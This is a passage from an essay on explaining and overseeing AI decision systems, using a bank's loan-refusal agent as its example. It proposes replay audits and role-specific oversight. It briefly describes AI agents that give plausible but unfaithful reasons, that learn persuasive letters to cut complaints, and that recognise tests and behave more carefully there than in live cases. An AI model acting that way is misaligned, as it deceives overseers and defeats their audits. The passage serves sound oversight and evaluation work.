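| | How it used them | "Refuse if the main contracts end within six months" |
| | How the model came to work this way | "Past borrowers with short contracts often defaulted" |
| Scope | One decision or group of decisions | Why the bank refused her |
| | The system's behaviour more generally | How it treats self-employed people |

They call any explanation constructed after the decision a "post-hoc rationalisation", even if it is correct. They think this kind is acceptable when a service robot has merely puzzled someone, but for accident investigations and legal compliance they would demand an explanation that comes from the decision process and also covers how the model was made. Recipients may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have, so the requirement has to specify the kind and give someone the access to check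 that it was provided.

Requiring that an agent's explanation "come from the system itself" is not enough, because a chain of thought meets that requirement but can still leave out the deciding factor.

For NIST, the US standards institute, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out what an explainable system should do:

- Explanation: it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
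- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A well-written but false explanation could satisfy the first two principles. The accuracy of an explanation is also separate from the accuracy of the decision, since an agent could refuse all the right people and misreport why. Phillips and colleagues noted that researchers had standard ways to measure the accuracy of decisions but were still developing measures for explanations.

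The principle about limits is easy to overlook. Its example is a bird classifier that is given a picture of an apple and should answer that it can't find a bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry to identify, the classifier should report that instead of guessing the species. Likewise, the bank's agent should hand an application to a person if it can't read a contract or has rarely seen the applicant's trade. The bank can't rely on the agent to detect every such case, so it should add some unreadable contracts to the queue and count how many the agent hands over.

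IEEE 7001, a 2021 engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines separate transparency levels from 0 to 5 for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A buyer can therefore demand different amounts of transparency for different audiences. For example, at level 3 users can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4 they can also ask what it would do in a given situation. The levels describe what people can ask for, so the buyer also needs a way to check the answers.

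Ozturk and Aydiner hold that a developer has established a property only under a stated test condition, with a criterion for success and a documented boundary for failure. A requirement for the bank might look like this:

1. Every refusal letter names the fact that made the difference.
2. Each month, an auditor picks 50 refusals at random and replays each one 100 times as it was and 100 times with the named fact changed to a typical value for approved applicants.
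3. A reason passes if the change lowers the refusal rate by at least 30 percentage points.
4. If more than five reasons fail, the agent may not refuse anyone until the bank has found out why.

The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but the bank can't adjust them after seeing the results. In the earlier example, later end dates lowered the decorator's refusal rate by 50 points, so the end-date reason would pass. With 100 replays of each version, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. With only 20 replays, it would be about 27 points, which is too much for a 30-point threshold. A scoring model that always gives the same output needs only one replay of each version.

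This test shows that the end dates mattered, but not what the agent took them to mean. The auditor can investigate that by keeping the dates and adding a signed contract with a new client. If the agent took the dates as a sign that her income would fall, it should now refuse her less often. If it treated any short contract as an incomplete document, the new client should make little difference.

### What each role needs

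| Role | Decision to make | Explanation that helps | How to check it | What current methods can't supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Should this decision or action go ahead? | A run-level semantic explanation, with links to the evidence | Open the evidence, and replay doubtful cases with the stated reason changed | A reliable live report of what the system believes and is aiming at |
| Auditor | Does the system meet the standard? | Numbers across many cases, and run-level explanations for a sample | Choose the cases and changes independently, and rerun the system | Proof that nothing else influenced the decisions |
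| Overseer | May anyone use the system, for what, and within what limits? | A training-history explanation, audit results and known limits | Appoint independent auditors, and compare past explanations with later evidence | Assurance about situations unlike those anyone has tested |

Most of this is achievable for the bank's scoring model. The operator can see the inputs, so the loan officer should get the figures the model used as well as the reasons for its score. She could then spot a dropped digit. An auditor can change postcodes, compare groups and retrain the model, leaving out each lender's records in turn. An overseer can ask why the bank needs a complicated model.

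An agent with access to outside systems is harder to oversee. Suppose the bank's agent can email applicants' clients and add entries to a credit register that other lenders use. A loan officer can reverse a refusal, but can't undo an email asking the decorator's client whether he plans to drop her. The operator therefore needs to know the purpose of an action and who allowed it before the agent acts. Anthropic's researchers found with Opus 4.7 that it is better to ask the agent who gave it permission than whether it has permission.

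Luckcuck and colleagues want operators and inspectors to be able to ask about actions a robot hasn't taken. In their example, a safety inspector asks a robot in a nuclear waste store why it can't go to a certain point. The robot does a dry run of the instruction and answers that the point is closer to a drum of waste than the robot is allowed to go. The dry run uses the same rules as a real run, so its result is good evidence of what the robot will do.

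If an inspector asks a language model the same kind of question, the answer is only the model's prediction about itself. It would be better to give the agent the forbidden instruction in a copy of the bank's systems and see what happens. Better still, the email software could block messages to anyone who isn't on an approved list. The answer to "why can't it email her clients?" would then be in a few lines of ordinary code, and wouldn't depend on the agent's beliefs or goals.

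According to Ozturk and Aydiner, auditors mainly need to know whether they can reconstruct what a system did without privileged access from its vendor. A bank that rents its model should therefore ensure by contract that auditors can run the exact version it used, even after the developer replaces it. The log also has to contain what reached the model, not just what the agent retrieved. In their own organisation's system, Ozturk and Aydiner found that an old method of packing documents had cut out the passage with the right answer in 118 of 221 selected cases. An auditor who saw only a list of retrieved documents would have had reason to think that the model had read those passages.

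An overseer can approve an agent for some actions and not others. Until the bank has better evidence, for example, the overseer could allow its agent to read files and recommend decisions, but not to refuse applicants or contact outsiders. The overseer can also require the bank to revisit its explanations of serious incidents after a few months and correct those that later tests contradict.

### How a requirement can fail

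A rule that every refusal must come with a reason can reward plausible stories. Zerilli and colleagues describe a 1978 study in which someone asked to push into the queue for a photocopier. People were more willing to agree when the person added "because I have to make copies", although that is why anyone uses a photocopier. The problem gets worse if the bank judges reasons by how few applicants complain and then trains the agent to reduce complaints, because the agent would learn to write convincing letters. Auditors should score reasons by replaying decisions, and should keep some of their tests from the developers so that nobody can train the agent specifically to pass them.

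Asking for completeness causes a different problem. The only complete account of a large network's calculation is the calculation itself, so a "full" explanation will be either unreadable or incomplete. A company that has to certify completeness also has a reason not to look for gaps. Requiring the company to state what it doesn't know is more useful. In the record format that Ozturk and Aydiner propose, for example, if a measurement is unavailable, the system has to record that and the reason, and may not fill in a zero or a default value. The bank could write to the decorator, "Our tests show that your contracts' end dates greatly increased the chance of refusal. We have not tested whether your trade also counted." This explanation is incomplete, but she would know to ask about her trade next.

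Tests can also fail because the model recognises them. It may then behave more carefully, or explain itself more candidly, than it does in live cases. The agent could easily recognise a test file with an invented applicant and a conspicuous note from the branch manager. Small edits to real applications, mixed into the ordinary queue, are harder to spot. The auditor can ask people and another language model to pick out the test files. If they can, the agent probably can too, but if they can't, the agent still might. The auditor should also compare the agent's decisions and reasons in tests with those in live cases. It can also be dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test, as when Mythos 5 treated real systems as part of an exercise.

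### When nobody can give a faithful explanation

If the bank can't find out why its agent refuses people, the simplest response is to restrict what the agent may do. The bank could let the agent approve loans but send every other application to a person. The bank could then explain every refusal, although an unfair agent could still approve some groups quickly and make others wait. A financial regulator could allow a hard-to-explain model for small loans only, or limit how far its estimates may reduce the capital a bank has to hold.

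The bank can also collect evidence that doesn't depend on any explanation. It could lend small amounts to a random sample of the people its agent would have refused and see how many repay. Some of these loans would not be repaid, and the bank would have to exclude people who clearly couldn't afford one. But the experiment would show whether the agent's refusals are any good, which data about approved borrowers can't show.

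When a decision calls for an individual explanation, as a disputed loan refusal does, a person may have to decide the case again, and this only helps if she makes up her own mind. A loan officer who reads the agent's fluent reasons first will tend to accept them, so she should read the file and write down her own view before she sees the recommendation. She also needs the time and authority to disagree. Her account of her reasons may be partly a rationalisation too, but the applicant can question her, give her facts that aren't in the file, and hold her to the same reasons in the next case.

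When the agent's actions are hard to reverse and the bank can neither restrict nor test them adequately, an overseer can reasonably refuse permission. Zerilli and colleagues are right that refusal has drawbacks too, because the loan officers who would do the job instead may make worse decisions. The overseer should therefore ask for evidence about the loan officers' record as well as the agent's.
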